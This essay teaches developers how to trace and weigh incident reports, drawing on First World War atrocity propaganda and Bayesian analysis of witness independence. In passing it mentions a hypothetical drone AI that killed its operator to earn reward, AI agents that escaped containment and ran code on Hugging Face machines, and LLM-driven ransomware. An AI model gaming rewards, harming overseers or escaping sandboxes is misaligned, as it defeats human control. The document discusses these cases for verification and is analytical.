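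The doubts then appeared in scholarly books on propaganda. The political scientist Harold Lasswell published *Propaganda Technique in the World War* in 1927. *Falsehood in War-time* (Ponsonby, 1928), written by a member of Parliament, went through at least ten impressions. Its publisher advertised its contents as "carefully documented lies" from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and America. H. C. Peterson's *Propaganda for War* later examined the campaign to draw the United States into the war.

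Critics like these had some good arguments. The committee's witnesses were unsworn and unnamed, and some of their testimony was wildly improbable. Critics also had reason to distrust the way governments had protected the report. After the United States entered the war, its propaganda agency, the Committee on Public Information, urged newspapers not to publish stories that might undermine the report. When a government discourages criticism of a document, it makes mistakes in the document hard to discover, and readers who learn of this later may reasonably wonder what else the government suppressed.

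The critics were wrong to treat the report's use as propaganda as evidence that its main charge was false, because Britain had good reason to publicise real massacres too. One historian quoted by History News Network called the report "in itself one of the worst atrocities of the war", but the report had understated the killing in Aarschot, where it missed most of the dead. Roads to the Great War (2018), a history blog, notes that doubts about the Allied accusations lasted for many years, as did the belief that Belgian civilians had fired on German troops.

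### What historians now accept

The main reassessment was John Horne and Alan Kramer's *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), based on years of research in Belgian, British, French and German archives. It estimates that the German army killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France, and attributes the killings to the army's false belief that francs-tireurs, or civilian snipers, were attacking its soldiers.

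The German historian Peter Hoeres, reviewing the German edition in 2004, objected that part of this argument was circular. Horne and Kramer had said their analysis confirmed official wartime estimates of the death toll, but their main sources for the toll were those same official inquiries. They had also reached part of the French figure by extrapolation. The Prussian army's files, which might have provided an independent check, were lost in the Second World War. Hoeres also thought Horne and Kramer had been much more critical of German sources than of Allied ones.

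This is a serious objection to treating the total as exact, but it does not cast doubt on whether the massacres happened. Even Hoeres, a hostile reviewer of the new research, regarded the looting, arson, shootings and rapes of Belgian and French civilians as undeniable. He also thought it certain that Belgium had not fought the "people's war" that Germany alleged. He did regard the stories of children's severed hands and raped nuns, which were among the most famous, as inventions.

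Historians still disagree about why the German army killed so many civilians. Lipkes accepts that soldiers were paranoid about snipers, but argues that commanders also used terror deliberately to speed the army's advance, which is closer to the Bryce committee's conclusion. One objection is that German sources do not support the idea of such a strategy. Another is that his book *Rehearsals* concentrates on the worst-hit towns around Liège, Namur and Brabant in August 1914, which makes it hard to explain why the army spared other places. The belief in snipers seems the better-supported explanation, though some officers may have welcomed an excuse for terror.

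### Did the committee act in good faith?

History News Network makes the harshest modern case against Bryce, arguing that as a historian he almost certainly recognised the stories of speared babies and mutilated women as standard wartime fables, hundreds of years old. In its account, Bryce apparently brushed aside the committee members' private doubts, the secretary's fruitless search for pregnant rape victims, and the discovery that a story about a member of Parliament sheltering two such women was fraudulent.

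The online article *Rape of Belgium* discusses the work of the historian Nicoletta Gullace, who argues that British propagandists were eager to shift the explanation for the war from the murder of an Austrian archduke to the invasion of neutral Belgium. She quotes two letters from Bryce in support. This helps to explain why the government wanted such a report, but Bryce could have believed strongly in Britain's cause without knowing that his evidence for it was false.

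Trevor Wilson suggests that committee members kept the sensational stories to protect the true ones, which would put their conduct somewhere between honest error and fraud. But Wilson is inferring what they feared, and no evidence has emerged that they reasoned this way. Lipkes thinks historians should stop treating the report as a prime example of untruthful propaganda.

The committee seems unlikely to have invented atrocities deliberately, since it reported only ten deaths in Aarschot when there had been 169. It seems more likely that the members believed the general accusation and then became careless about stories that fitted it. They still deserve a good deal of blame, because they had been warned about some of those stories before publishing them.

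### Did the false stories cause disbelief in the 1940s?

A more serious charge against the report is that the exposure of false atrocity stories from 1914 made British officials in the Second World War doubt true reports that Germany was exterminating the Jews. There is some evidence for this, but it supports a narrower claim.

Jan Karski, a liaison officer of the Polish underground, reached London in November 1942. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Great Britain & the Holocaust*, which draws on a 2005 *Times* article, he told William Cavendish-Bentinck about the mass murder of Jews in the Warsaw ghetto and at the Belzec camp. Cavendish-Bentinck chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which coordinated British intelligence. In December 1942 the Allies publicly condemned the destruction of European Jewry, so by then the British government had officially accepted that the mass murder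 was happening.

Some officials still doubted important parts of the reports. In August 1943 Roger Allen, a senior Foreign Office official who worked closely with Cavendish-Bentinck, wrote that he could "never understand" what advantage a gas chamber had over a machine gun or starvation. He also complained that the reports were very general and tended to come from Jewish sources. That month Cavendish-Bentinck said that Poles and Jews were exaggerating German atrocities to stiffen British resolve. Cavendish-Bentinck had access to decrypted German police and SS messages that mentioned the persecution and killing, so he did not have to depend on Polish and Jewish witnesses.

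Allen could not see the point of the method and distrusted the people reporting it, reasons for doubt that had little to do with 1914. Cavendish-Bentinck, however, said the reports of gas chambers reminded him of the First World War story that Germans had made fat from human corpses. He complained that this lie had led people to dismiss true accounts of German crimes, yet he used it as a reason to doubt the gas chamber reports, which were true.

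His remark shows that at least one senior official had the earlier stories in mind, but not that they caused his disbelief. He already thought that Poles and Jews exaggerated, and he might have cited the corpse story because it supported this belief.

The historians whose work Wallis surveys mostly emphasise other causes. Walter Laqueur found that the Allies had plenty of information, and he attributed their inaction partly to fear, reckless optimism and a failure of imagination. Bernard Wasserstein blamed bureaucratic indifference and the low priority that officials gave to Jews during a total war. Tony Kushner argued that people raised in a liberal culture had trouble understanding Nazi antisemitism. Wallis disagrees with Kushner and argues that the British understood the violence perfectly well but felt less compassion for Jewish victims than for others.

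Wallis's research on the 1930s is evidence against the claim that the exposure of the old stories made the British generally unwilling to believe in atrocities. Reports from Abyssinia, Spain and China provoked widespread indignation in Britain. This evidence isn't conclusive, since it is easier to believe in the bombing of a town than in factories for killing people. But it is hard to blame a general loss of trust when the same public had been ready to believe so many other reports only a few years earlier.

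Disbelief also doesn't explain everything officials did. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, removed every reference to the murder of Jews from his report on Karski's visit. He also refused to let Karski speak to Winston Churchill, saying it was his duty to protect an elderly and overworked prime minister from too many petitioners. These decisions kept the information from Churchill whether or not anyone in the Foreign Office believed it.

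The government also did not hurry to publish another report like Bryce's. In July 1943 a member of Parliament asked for a comprehensive, up-to-date account of German atrocities in occupied Europe. According to Hansard (1943), the minister replied that a planned United Nations commission on war crimes would prepare one, but that he could not promise it would be published. He did not mention the Bryce report. Memories of 1915 gave sceptics such as Cavendish-Bentinck a ready argument and may have made officials more cautious, but there is little evidence that they had a greater effect than that.

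## Tracing a report to its first source

The Bryce committee never asked its witnesses where their stories came from, so nobody could follow one back from the examiner's notes to the person who first told it. A developer that receives an incident report should try to do this before judging the report. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the earliest version, by asking each teller where they got the story.
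2. List every retelling in order, with its date and its teller.
3. Mark what each retelling added, dropped or reworded.
4. Identify who could have observed the event, and from where.
5. Ask what that person would gain if others believed the story.

Suppose a journalist writes that a coding agent "stole" a law firm's files. She got the story from a consultant, who got it from a friend at the firm, who had read a support ticket. The ticket records only that 4,000 files left the network at 2 a.m. under the agent's account. The friend guessed that nobody had requested the transfer, and the consultant supplied the word "stole". Once the developer has traced the story back to the ticket, it has a smaller claim it can check and knows it needs to speak to whoever wrote the ticket.

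A report is easiest to trace for someone who was there when it started. The historian Marc Bloch (1921), in *Réflexions d'un historien sur les fausses nouvelles de la guerre*, described a rumour from September 1917, when he was serving in a French infantry regiment north of the town of Braisne. The regiment captured a German sentry, and Bloch questioned him. The man came from Bremen, which in French is Brème. Soon afterwards, gunners and supply drivers were saying that the prisoner had kept a business in Braisne before the war, and that the Germans had had spies everywhere.

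Somebody had heard "Braisne" for "Brème", and the spy story grew from that mistake. Nobody needed to lie to start it, and nobody gained anything from it. Bloch thought the mishearing spread because French soldiers already believed that Germany had covered the country with spies before the war. He concluded that almost any incident can start a false story, but that the story spreads widely only if it fits what people already think.

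A developer should therefore look most closely at the retelling in which a report starts to match what people already fear, such as when "the agent connected to another server" becomes "the agent escaped".

Some rumours have no single first source. In late August 1914, many people in Britain believed that tens of thousands of Russian soldiers had landed in Scotland on their way to the Western Front. The British historian Charles Oman tentatively suggested that the rumour began when people saw Russian staff officers in Edinburgh or Russian reservists in Liverpool. Bloch pointed out that the same rumour had circulated in France around the same time, with the Russians landing at Marseille. He suspected that it had started separately in several places, wherever anxious people saw unfamiliar uniforms or heard a language they didn't know, though he admitted that he hadn't done the research to prove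 it. If he was right, someone looking for one original liar would have failed to find one, and might have wrongly concluded that the source could no longer be traced.

### How the franc-tireur legend grew

The belief that Belgian civilians were shooting at German troops also grew out of honest mistakes. Van Langenhove (1916) traced many of the stories behind it in *Comment naît un cycle de légendes*. As a Belgian sociologist who worked with a Belgian documentation office during the war, he had an obvious interest in the result. He took his examples only from German sources to answer the objection that he was biased.

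The invading soldiers were exhausted and new to combat. They had grown up on tales of French francs-tireurs in the war of 1870, and their manuals told them how to deal with rebellious civilians, which suggested that they would meet some. One of Bloch's best examples of the resulting mistakes comes from van Langenhove. Many Belgian houses had small openings in the front wall, covered by metal plates, where painters and plasterers fixed their scaffolding. German builders didn't use them, and soldiers expecting snipers took them for rifle loopholes. If a stray bullet then hit the street, the troops blamed a house with these openings and burned it. A pamphlet sold in aid of the Red Cross later claimed that specialist technicians had installed the loopholes, so the Belgians must have planned their ambushes well in advance.

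The soldiers who first misread the walls had nothing to gain from the mistake, but Bloch noticed that this changed once they had acted on it. Men who had burned houses and shot the people in them needed the snipers to be real, because otherwise they had murdered innocent people. An engineer who has shut down a customer's service because of a false alarm is in a similar but much milder position. The last of the five steps needs repeating for each date on the list, because someone can make an honest report and later acquire a motive to defend it.

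Wounded soldiers carried the stories into Germany. In September 1914, a writer for the *Kölnische Volkszeitung*, a Catholic newspaper in Cologne, sat on the boulevard benches and listened to passers-by question the soldiers. The questioners suggested the answers and treated silence as a yes. The writer was convinced that they then repeated the conversation elsewhere as a soldier's personal experience. Van Langenhove thought the soldiers were also under pressure, because many had seen nothing heroic and a crowd was waiting to hear from them.

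Dates alone could expose some of the stories. On 13 August the same Cologne newspaper printed wounded men's accounts of treacherous street fighting in Liège, in which civilians fired from windows and cellars and a mob sawed off a fallen soldier's legs. According to van Langenhove, the first days of the occupation of Liège were completely calm, and the first incident between troops and residents came on the night of 20 August, a week after the article. The newspaper itself added that women could well have joined in the shooting, because many worked in the city's arms factories and knew how to handle a rifle. This made the story more plausible but gave no evidence that the shooting had occurred.

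Retelling could also disguise which side a story came from. On 7 August the Amsterdam newspaper *De Telegraaf* described a battle at Herstal, near Liège, in which women poured boiling oil and water on German troops. At least two small Belgian newspapers reprinted the story in good faith. When communications improved, Belgians learned that there had been no battle and the town was undamaged. But in 1915 German pamphleteers reproduced such articles as admissions by the Belgian press, and one of them printed the Herstal article in facsimile. German readers could now see an authentic page of a Belgian newspaper that seemed to confess to the people's war Germany alleged, although the newspaper had only reprinted a Dutch report.

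The best checks on these stories came from Germany. In many of them, Belgian priests led the attacks, and German Catholics feared that Protestants would turn on them. Pax, an association of priests based in Cologne, began investigating. It could test only stories with a definite detail, such as a place, a name or a regiment's number, and it needed the army's help to do so. The army had reason to refuse because the Kaiser had publicly endorsed the accusations in a telegram to President Wilson on 8 September. But the general staff was worried about religious conflict at home, and on 17 September it told commanders to act against the rumours.

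The army's enquiries found no basis for stories that supposed eyewitnesses had told with complete certainty. Van Langenhove gives the example of a soldier who wrote to his wife that he had seen a dozen priests under sentence of death in the citadel at Liège. The letter seemed convincing because it came from the front and the soldier said he had been there, but an investigation found no basis for his story.

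Pax was not neutral, and it had little interest in whether the Belgian population was innocent. Apart from tales of mutilation, it mostly left the accusations against ordinary civilians unchallenged, so Germans went on believing them. Investigations started by an interested party often have this weakness. A company that supplied one component of an AI agent may honestly prove that the component didn't fail, then lose interest in finding out what did.

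Pax couldn't test vague stories because they contained nothing to check. A developer shouldn't treat a report as more credible because it can't be disproved. If a report gives no time, account name or system, the developer should ask for one of them before committing significant resources.

Commanders also reinforced the belief by repeating it. In Dokumente/Documents' *Crimes de guerre* (2012), a review of the French edition of Horne and Kramer's book, Eugène Berg describes the episode as mass self-suggestion on a scale probably unmatched in a modern army. He notes that the high command told troops to expect civilian resistance and impose collective punishments. A soldier who had heard a rumour from a supply driver then heard it again as a warning from headquarters. He had good reason to take the warning seriously, but the officers who issued it had mostly heard the same rumours.

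### Sworn statements in the German White Book

On 10 May 1915 the German government published a White Book, a volume of official documents that accused Belgium of waging an illegal people's war. Its sworn depositions looked stronger than the Bryce committee's unsworn ones, but the compilers had manipulated some of the testimony. The tracing procedure would have exposed weaknesses in the White Book even if every witness had been sincere and every page accurate.

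Morgan translated the deposition of a soldier named Hugo Lagershausen. After officials had reminded him what an oath meant, Lagershausen said that on 6 August he had come across about fifteen badly wounded Germans in a farmhouse near Chênée. He said four or five of them had had their eyes gouged out, and some had lost fingers. Six or seven Belgian civilians were in the house, giving the wounded men drinks. He saw no weapons on the civilians, and he couldn't say whether there was blood on their hands, because they had put them in their pockets.

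Morgan mocked this, remarking that these must have been some of the mildest-mannered men who ever cut a throat. A more useful criticism is that Lagershausen saw terrible wounds and people giving water to the wounded, but did not see anybody inflict the wounds. Shell fragments can also destroy eyes and fingers. The German government used his statement as evidence of mutilation by civilians, but that part was an inference, and the oath did not support it.

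The accusation that the Belgian government had organised the resistance was weaker still. Morgan found only two depositions supporting it. In one, a German resident of Brussels said that his servant had tried to hand in a revolver, as official notices required, and had come back saying that a police commissioner had told him not to bother. In the other, a lieutenant swore that an officer had once shown him a document inviting Belgians to fight for pay. The lieutenant didn't name the officer, nobody identified the town hall where the officer had supposedly found the document, and the White Book didn't reproduce it. An investigator therefore couldn't have traced this claim back any further than the lieutenant.

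Morgan was a British official writing in wartime, and much of his case rests on how unlikely the German stories sound. He found it absurd that Andenne, a town of about 8,000 people, would attack a passing force that he put at 7,000 men or more. He was right about Andenne, but people sometimes behave absurdly, and he didn't hold his own side's stories to the same standard. He praised the Bryce report without reservation, although it included the story of the child nailed to a door at Haecht. His questions about who had seen the document and where it was are a better test than plausibility because they apply equally well to either side's evidence.

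### When a retelling changes a word

The most notorious false story of the later war years began with a real German newspaper article. In April 1917 a correspondent for the Berlin *Lokal-Anzeiger* mentioned driving past a *Kadaververwertungsanstalt* behind the front, a plant that turned carcasses into oil and animal feed. In ordinary German a *Kadaver* is a dead animal. On 17 April *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* reported that the plant was boiling down dead German soldiers. They set the German article beside a much longer and more gruesome account from a Belgian newspaper, which described bodies arriving by train and the machinery inside the plant.

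The two articles seemed to support each other when they were printed together. The German correspondent was a named man who could have seen or at least smelled the plant, but he had not mentioned soldiers. The long account of soldiers came from the Belgian article, which had no named witness, and British readers gave it the correspondent's authority.

Looking up *Kadaver* in a dictionary would not quite have settled the matter. Defenders of the story found examples of Germans using the word for human bodies, particularly in anatomy, so they could claim that the translation was at least possible. It was more useful to ask whether anyone identifiable had seen human remains enter the building, and nobody had. In 1925 the British government publicly accepted Germany's denial.

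The debunking also needs to be traced to its source. That same year, American newspapers reported that Brigadier General John Charteris, a former head of British army intelligence, had boasted of creating the story by switching the captions on two photographs. Charteris denied saying this. People who disliked wartime propaganda believed his supposed confession as easily as others had believed the factory story.

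In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its human operator because the operator kept stopping it from earning points. News organisations around the world repeated the story. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the "simulation" was a thought experiment. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation.

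Tracing this story to its earliest version would have led to a named colonel with the right job, speaking in public, which might well have convinced a careful reader. It takes the fourth step to catch the mistake. Nobody had said when the simulation took place, which software it used or who had watched it, and one email asking Hamilton for those details would have been enough. As he pointed out, the underlying worry was still reasonable. A thought experiment can show that a reward scheme is badly designed, even though it isn't evidence that a drone did anything.

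The error in the PromptLock case was different, because the software existed. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and this program used a language model to write its attack code as it ran. ESET's analysts had found the sample on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. They said it looked like a proof of concept and that they had not seen anyone use it in an attack, but many headlines left this out. Researchers at New York University then recognised the program as their own prototype, which they had uploaded during testing.

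ESET could tell from the file what the program did, but not who had written it or why. The finding that a language model could run such an attack remained true and worth acting on. But a developer that had treated PromptLock as evidence of a criminal campaign would have been looking for victims who didn't exist.

### Knowing who the witness is

On 10 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a fifteen-year-old girl identified only as Nayirah spoke to a human rights caucus in the US Congress. She said she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them on the floor to die. The organisers said they were withholding her full name to protect her family in Kuwait.

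Nayirah's testimony was already the earliest version of what she claimed to have seen, so there were no retellings to trace. But her audience did not know the answer to the fifth question. She was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States, and her story had been heavily promoted by Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm running a campaign to increase American support for war against Iraq. Journalists revealed her identity in 1992, after the war had ended, and she turned out not to have seen what she described.

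Meanwhile, the incubator story had gained support from people and organisations with no obvious stake in it. President George H. W. Bush repeated it in speeches. Amnesty International said in a December 1990 report that more than 300 premature babies had died, and withdrew the claim after the war. An American reader in January 1991 could reasonably have thought that Amnesty would not print such a figure without good evidence. A respected organisation's endorsement adds support to a claim when the organisation has done its own checking. Finding out whether it has means asking whom it interviewed and what those people could have seen.

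Listeners who knew that Nayirah was the ambassador's daughter would have looked for another witness from the hospital before repeating her story, though they would have had only three months to find one before the war began. The relationship did not prove that she was lying, since diplomats' children can witness crimes and people connected to a victim often know more than anyone else.

MIT's name similarly lent credibility to a figure about AI crime. In 2025 a working paper by researchers at MIT's business school and the security company Safe Security attributed about 80 percent of ransomware attacks to AI. Security specialists, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that the paper gave no evidence for its claims that one criminal group after another used AI. MIT withdrew the paper that autumn, but people had already been quoting the figure as an MIT finding.

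Anyone who traced the 80 percent figure would have found only the authors' classification of the attacks. Nobody had observed AI at work in most of them. A company that sells protection against cyberattacks benefits when customers think attacks are becoming more sophisticated, which was a reason to ask for the data behind the classification. But the figure would have been just as unsupported if a charity had published it.

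### Reports that people fabricate with AI

For most of history, a report's length and technical detail were some evidence that it was honest, because making up such a report took skill and effort. Language models have made such reports much easier to fabricate.

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, used to pay rewards to people who found security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, began receiving confident reports of flaws that did not exist. One report in 2025 included realistic-looking crash data and described a fault in a function that had never been part of curl. A maintainer could disprove that claim by searching the code, but other reports took experienced volunteers hours to disprove. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, which removed the incentive to send careless reports in bulk.

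Rejecting every AI-written report would have been a mistake, however. Other researchers were using AI tools to find dozens of genuine bugs in curl. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg was describing a different problem, with less rubbish but a great many good reports to get through. AI authorship is now weak evidence of whether a report is true. It is more useful to check the easiest details first, such as whether the function, account or file in the report exists.

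In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user fabricated a report about a large food delivery company. Claiming to be a developer there, the user wrote that the company calculated a "desperation score" for its drivers so it could pay the neediest ones less. Tens of thousands of people upvoted the post. When the technology journalist Casey Newton got in touch, the user sent him a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page internal document full of technical language. Newton checked the badge with a Google tool that detects the hidden watermark in images made by Google's AI, and the tool found one. The user soon stopped replying.

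Newton was lucky that the badge image had a watermark the tool could recognise. A different image generator might not have left one, and finding no watermark would not have shown that the badge was real. The document was also poor evidence of who had sent it. Newton could have learned more from a message sent from a company email account, or from a colleague who could confirm that the person worked there.

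Many readers believed the post because delivery companies had a bad reputation for how they treated drivers. Bloch described the same mechanism, but he also warned that distrust can be as careless as belief. At the front he had seen the same man believe an absurd tale and then scornfully reject a well-established fact. A safety team that has just been fooled by a forgery is likely to treat the next whistleblower badly, even if the new documents are genuine.

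### Source laundering

AI can also make a report's source harder to trace when nobody intends to deceive. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a study of 2026 agent security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Raftari (2026) calls one way this happens *source laundering*. A chatbot writes a paragraph and puts a publisher's name beside it without showing which sentence the publisher supports. Readers see a trustworthy name next to a claim and assume that the publisher supports it.

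The German pamphleteers who reprinted the Herstal story achieved much the same effect by hand. But an AI search tool can do it in every paragraph of an answer, and the reader may be an engineer with ten minutes to brief an executive.

Raftari sorted each important claim into one of three levels of evidence. Level A is primary evidence from an accountable source, such as a party to the incident, a regulator or a technical report. Level B is reputable secondary reporting that makes clear where the claim came from. Level C covers inference, unverified summaries and anything found only in an AI-generated answer. Level C claims can suggest questions to investigate but cannot establish facts.

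Raftari tested an AI-generated account of the Hugging Face break-in this way. The account's broad outline was correct, including the internal security test, the unintended internet access and the communication between agents. But its claim that the agents had "escaped virtual containment" merged several separate failures into one event, and its claim that they had "acted independently" hid the role of their shared infrastructure and repeated test runs. An engineer who relied on that wording might have strengthened one sandbox and left the shared infrastructure unchanged.

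The levels are most useful when combined with the question of who could have observed the event. The table applies both to three claims that Raftari discusses, which come from OpenAI's technical report, statements Google gave to journalists, and the AI-generated account.

| Claim | Earliest identifiable source | Who could have observed it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines | OpenAI's technical report | OpenAI and Hugging Face, from their records | A |
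| Google's Gemini stopped in all three cases where it entered a real organisation's systems | Google, quoted by Reuters and the *Guardian* | Google and Irregular, the company running the test | B |
| The agents "acted independently" | The AI-generated account | Nobody identified | C |

The Gemini claim has appeared in two newspapers and an academic paper, but it still comes from Google. Raftari treats the details of the case as provisional because Google had published no technical report on it, and writes that Google "said" the model stopped. A developer summarising the case for its own staff should keep that attribution. Without it, the next reader can't tell that the claim came from the company whose model was involved.

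A serious limitation of the scheme is that Level A measures how close a source is to the event and whether anyone can be held responsible for it, but not whether the source is reliable. The German White Book would qualify as Level A because it was a signed official publication by a party to the events, full of sworn statements from people who had been there. Raftari acknowledges that participants wrote much of the public record on the 2026 incidents, and does not claim forensic independence for the analysis. The levels help stop an invented or distorted claim from passing as a sourced one, but they need to be used with the fifth step of the tracing procedure, because a primary source can have the strongest motive to mislead.

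### What tracing means for anonymous insiders

Employees who report safety problems often have good reason to hide their names. They can lose their jobs and may struggle to find another in a small industry. If a developer, regulator or journalist insists on tracing every claim to an identified person, the people who know most may say nothing. That would be a serious loss, because an insider's account may be the only candid one if, as McGregor warned, fear of lawsuits has kept the company from writing its own.

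Investigators can verify a source's identity without publishing it. One trusted person can confirm who the source is, record what the source was in a position to see, and keep the name from everyone else. Journalists have long worked this way. The Bryce committee could have done the same, but it made little use of the names it held.

Readers usually need to know the source's position and interests. They learn far more from "an engineer on the team that reviews the agent's logs, who read the log herself and is in a pay dispute with the company" than from the engineer's name. Nayirah's family may well have needed protection, but her sponsors could still have said that she was a close relative of a senior Kuwaiti official. That would have alerted listeners to her interest without naming her.

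In a small team, even a job description can identify a source. The checker may then have to publish a vaguer description, for example that the source had direct access to the relevant records, and accept that readers will give the report less weight. The source should see and approve the description before anyone else reads it.

It matters who checks a report. McGregor recommends that companies have their own lawyers turn incident records into engineering requirements without increasing legal liability. This may be a sensible way to learn from incidents, but a lawyer whose job is to protect the company is the wrong person to hold a whistleblower's name. An outside lawyer or an independent ombudsman would be better, provided the company cannot demand the name from them. McGregor also notes that people in aviation report failures because they know the system exists to prevent a recurrence.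 If even one manager used the tracing procedure to find a leaker, that confidence could be destroyed for years.

Confirming a source's identity establishes only whether that person could have known about the event. A real employee may be repeating gossip, as the Canadian soldiers near Ypres sincerely repeated the story of their crucified comrades. The checker should therefore always ask whether the source saw the event or heard about it. Reports from insiders who will not give their names to anyone can still be useful if they contain details that the developer can look up, such as a time, a run number or the name of a deleted file. Pax never needed to meet the soldiers whose stories it disproved, because a regiment's number was enough to start an enquiry.

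## Testing whether agreeing reports are independent

After tracing each report as far back as it can, a developer may still have several that agree, from people with no obvious connection. Three such reports are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends heavily on how likely it is that all three came from the same source.

### What three reports are worth

A report supports a claim if people would be more likely to make the report when the claim is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* measures how many times more likely they would be to make it. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds.

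In an invented case, three users share a project with an AI agent, and nobody else could have noticed if the agent acted outside its permissions. Before hearing from them, the developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it did, or odds of 1 to 99. Each user would report a real violation with probability 0.5, since people miss things or don't bother to write in. Each would report a violation that never happened with probability 0.1, perhaps after misreading a normal action. The likelihood ratio for each report is therefore 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5.

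One report changes the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5 percent. If all three users write in independently, the developer multiplies the original odds by 5 three times. The odds become 125 to 99, a probability of about 56 percent.

Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all three are repeating one source, such as a colleague's message. In that case they are worth only one report. The probability of receiving all three is then:

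- if the claim is true, 0.8 × 0.5³ + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2
- if the claim is false, 0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0208

The ratio falls from 125 to about 9.6, and the probability from 56 percent to about 9 percent.

Most of the drop comes from the second calculation. Three users would independently make the same mistake only one time in a thousand, but a single source would be mistaken one time in ten, and the others would then repeat the mistake. Under these assumptions, the agreement should also raise the developer's estimate of the chance of a common source from 20 percent to about 92 percent.

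The 20 percent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the developer called the users and became 99 percent sure that they had no common source, the probability of a violation would rise to about 40 percent. Without those calls, a fourth agreeing report would lower the probability to 7 percent.

The example also assumes that only three people could have noticed the problem. If ten could have, and seven said nothing, each silent user multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.9, and the ratio for three fully independent reports drops from 125 to about 2. Before counting complaints, a developer with thousands of users needs to know how many of them could have seen the problem.

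### When unanimity becomes suspicious

Adding more unanimous reports to the example has an odd effect.

| Unanimous reports | Ratio if independent | Probability | Ratio with a 20% chance of one source | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 | 20% | 10.7 | 10% |
| 3 | 125 | 56% | 9.6 | 9% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 97% | 6.2 | 6% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 5% |

If the reports may share a source, the ratio peaks at two reports and then falls back towards 5, the value for a single report. This happens because independent witnesses don't always report a violation. Even if one occurred, ten independent users would all report it only about once in a thousand times, while ten people repeating one source would always agree. A common source therefore becomes more likely as the number of unanimous reports grows.

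Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They used experimental results in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They assumed that 1 percent of line-ups were so badly arranged that witnesses chose the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. Starting from 50 percent, the probability of guilt peaked at three unanimous witnesses and never reached 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 was bad, ten unanimous identifications were weaker evidence than three.

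They connect this to an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant if all the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, voted to convict. Similarly, in the agent example, the ratio is about 13.9 if two users report the violation and the third says nothing happened, compared with 9.6 if all three report it. The third user's denial is evidence against the violation, but it also shows that the three weren't all repeating one source.

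This depends on copying being all or nothing. If each user had heard some gossip but then looked for themselves, every report would still add a little evidence, and enough of them could make a strong case. Gunn and colleagues note that when a faulty test still carries some information, confidence likewise dips and later recovers. A developer should therefore treat unanimity as a reason to look for the equivalent of a badly arranged line-up, not as proof of a mistake.

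### What counts as independence

Reports of a real event will resemble one another because the event caused them all. Philosophers who study testimony therefore require *conditional independence*, a weaker condition than full independence. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) explains it as each report being directly influenced only by the fact it describes. Under this condition, if the developer already knew whether the agent had broken its permissions, hearing from one user should not change its estimate of whether another would complain.

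Olsson cites the philosopher C. I. Lewis's argument that agreement alone cannot count for much, because if it did, unreliable witnesses could serve the truth by coordinating their stories. Slight influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of agreement but does not eliminate it. Witnesses must also have some credibility. If users were just as likely to report a violation when none had occurred as when one had, the likelihood ratio for each report would be 1, and the combined ratio for a thousand independent reports would still be 1.

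*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that this last point doesn't hold when witnesses agree on incidental details. Two people guessing at random could easily both say "the agent deleted something", but they would be unlikely to both name the same obscure folder. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, describes the related idea that a story can be "too odd not to be true". Several independent witnesses to an unlikely story can deserve more confidence than the same number telling a likelier one, because they would rarely invent the same strange thing. But copying explains a shared oddity just as well as truth does, so this reasoning is only as strong as the evidence that the witnesses were independent.

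Bovens and Hartmann also modelled how a listener should judge witnesses whose reliability is unknown. In their model, a reliable witness tells the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether people reason this way. Participants trusted a source less after it made an unlikely claim. Their trust recovered as other sources agreed, but fell again when participants learned that the sources shared a background, such as having attended the same poor school.

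The Bryce committee and its examiners moved from doubt to conviction, the first two stages, but never reached the third because nobody had asked what the witnesses had in common.

### Had the Belgian witnesses communicated?

The Committee on Alleged German Outrages wrote that its witnesses had not communicated and knew "nothing of one another's statements". Perhaps few of them had read another witness's deposition, but two people can still tell the same false story if they heard it in the same dormitory.

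Many refugees had stayed in the same dormitories. *Belgian Refugees in Britain 1914-1919* (Declercq, 2024) reports an estimated 26,000 Belgians arriving at Folkestone on 15 October 1914 alone. Most refugees went from the south-eastern ports to London centres such as Alexandra Palace and Earls Court, and then to local communities that had offered to take them. The BBC's *How Did Britain Handle Its Biggest Wave of Refugees Ever?* says Earls Court could hold around 4,000 people at a time and that 100,000 passed through in total. So a barrister in Glasgow and another in Cardiff could take matching statements from two people who had slept in the same hall a month earlier. The committee treated the different places and dates as evidence of independence, but they showed only where the witnesses had ended up.

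The refugees also had newspapers in common. Exile papers were published in French and Dutch, and British papers printed most atrocity stories without corroboration. *German "Atrocities" and Franco-German Opinion, 1914* (Horne and Kramer, 1994) reports that rumours of atrocities were in print within a few days of the invasion. A witness who spoke to an examiner in November could have been reading such stories for three months.

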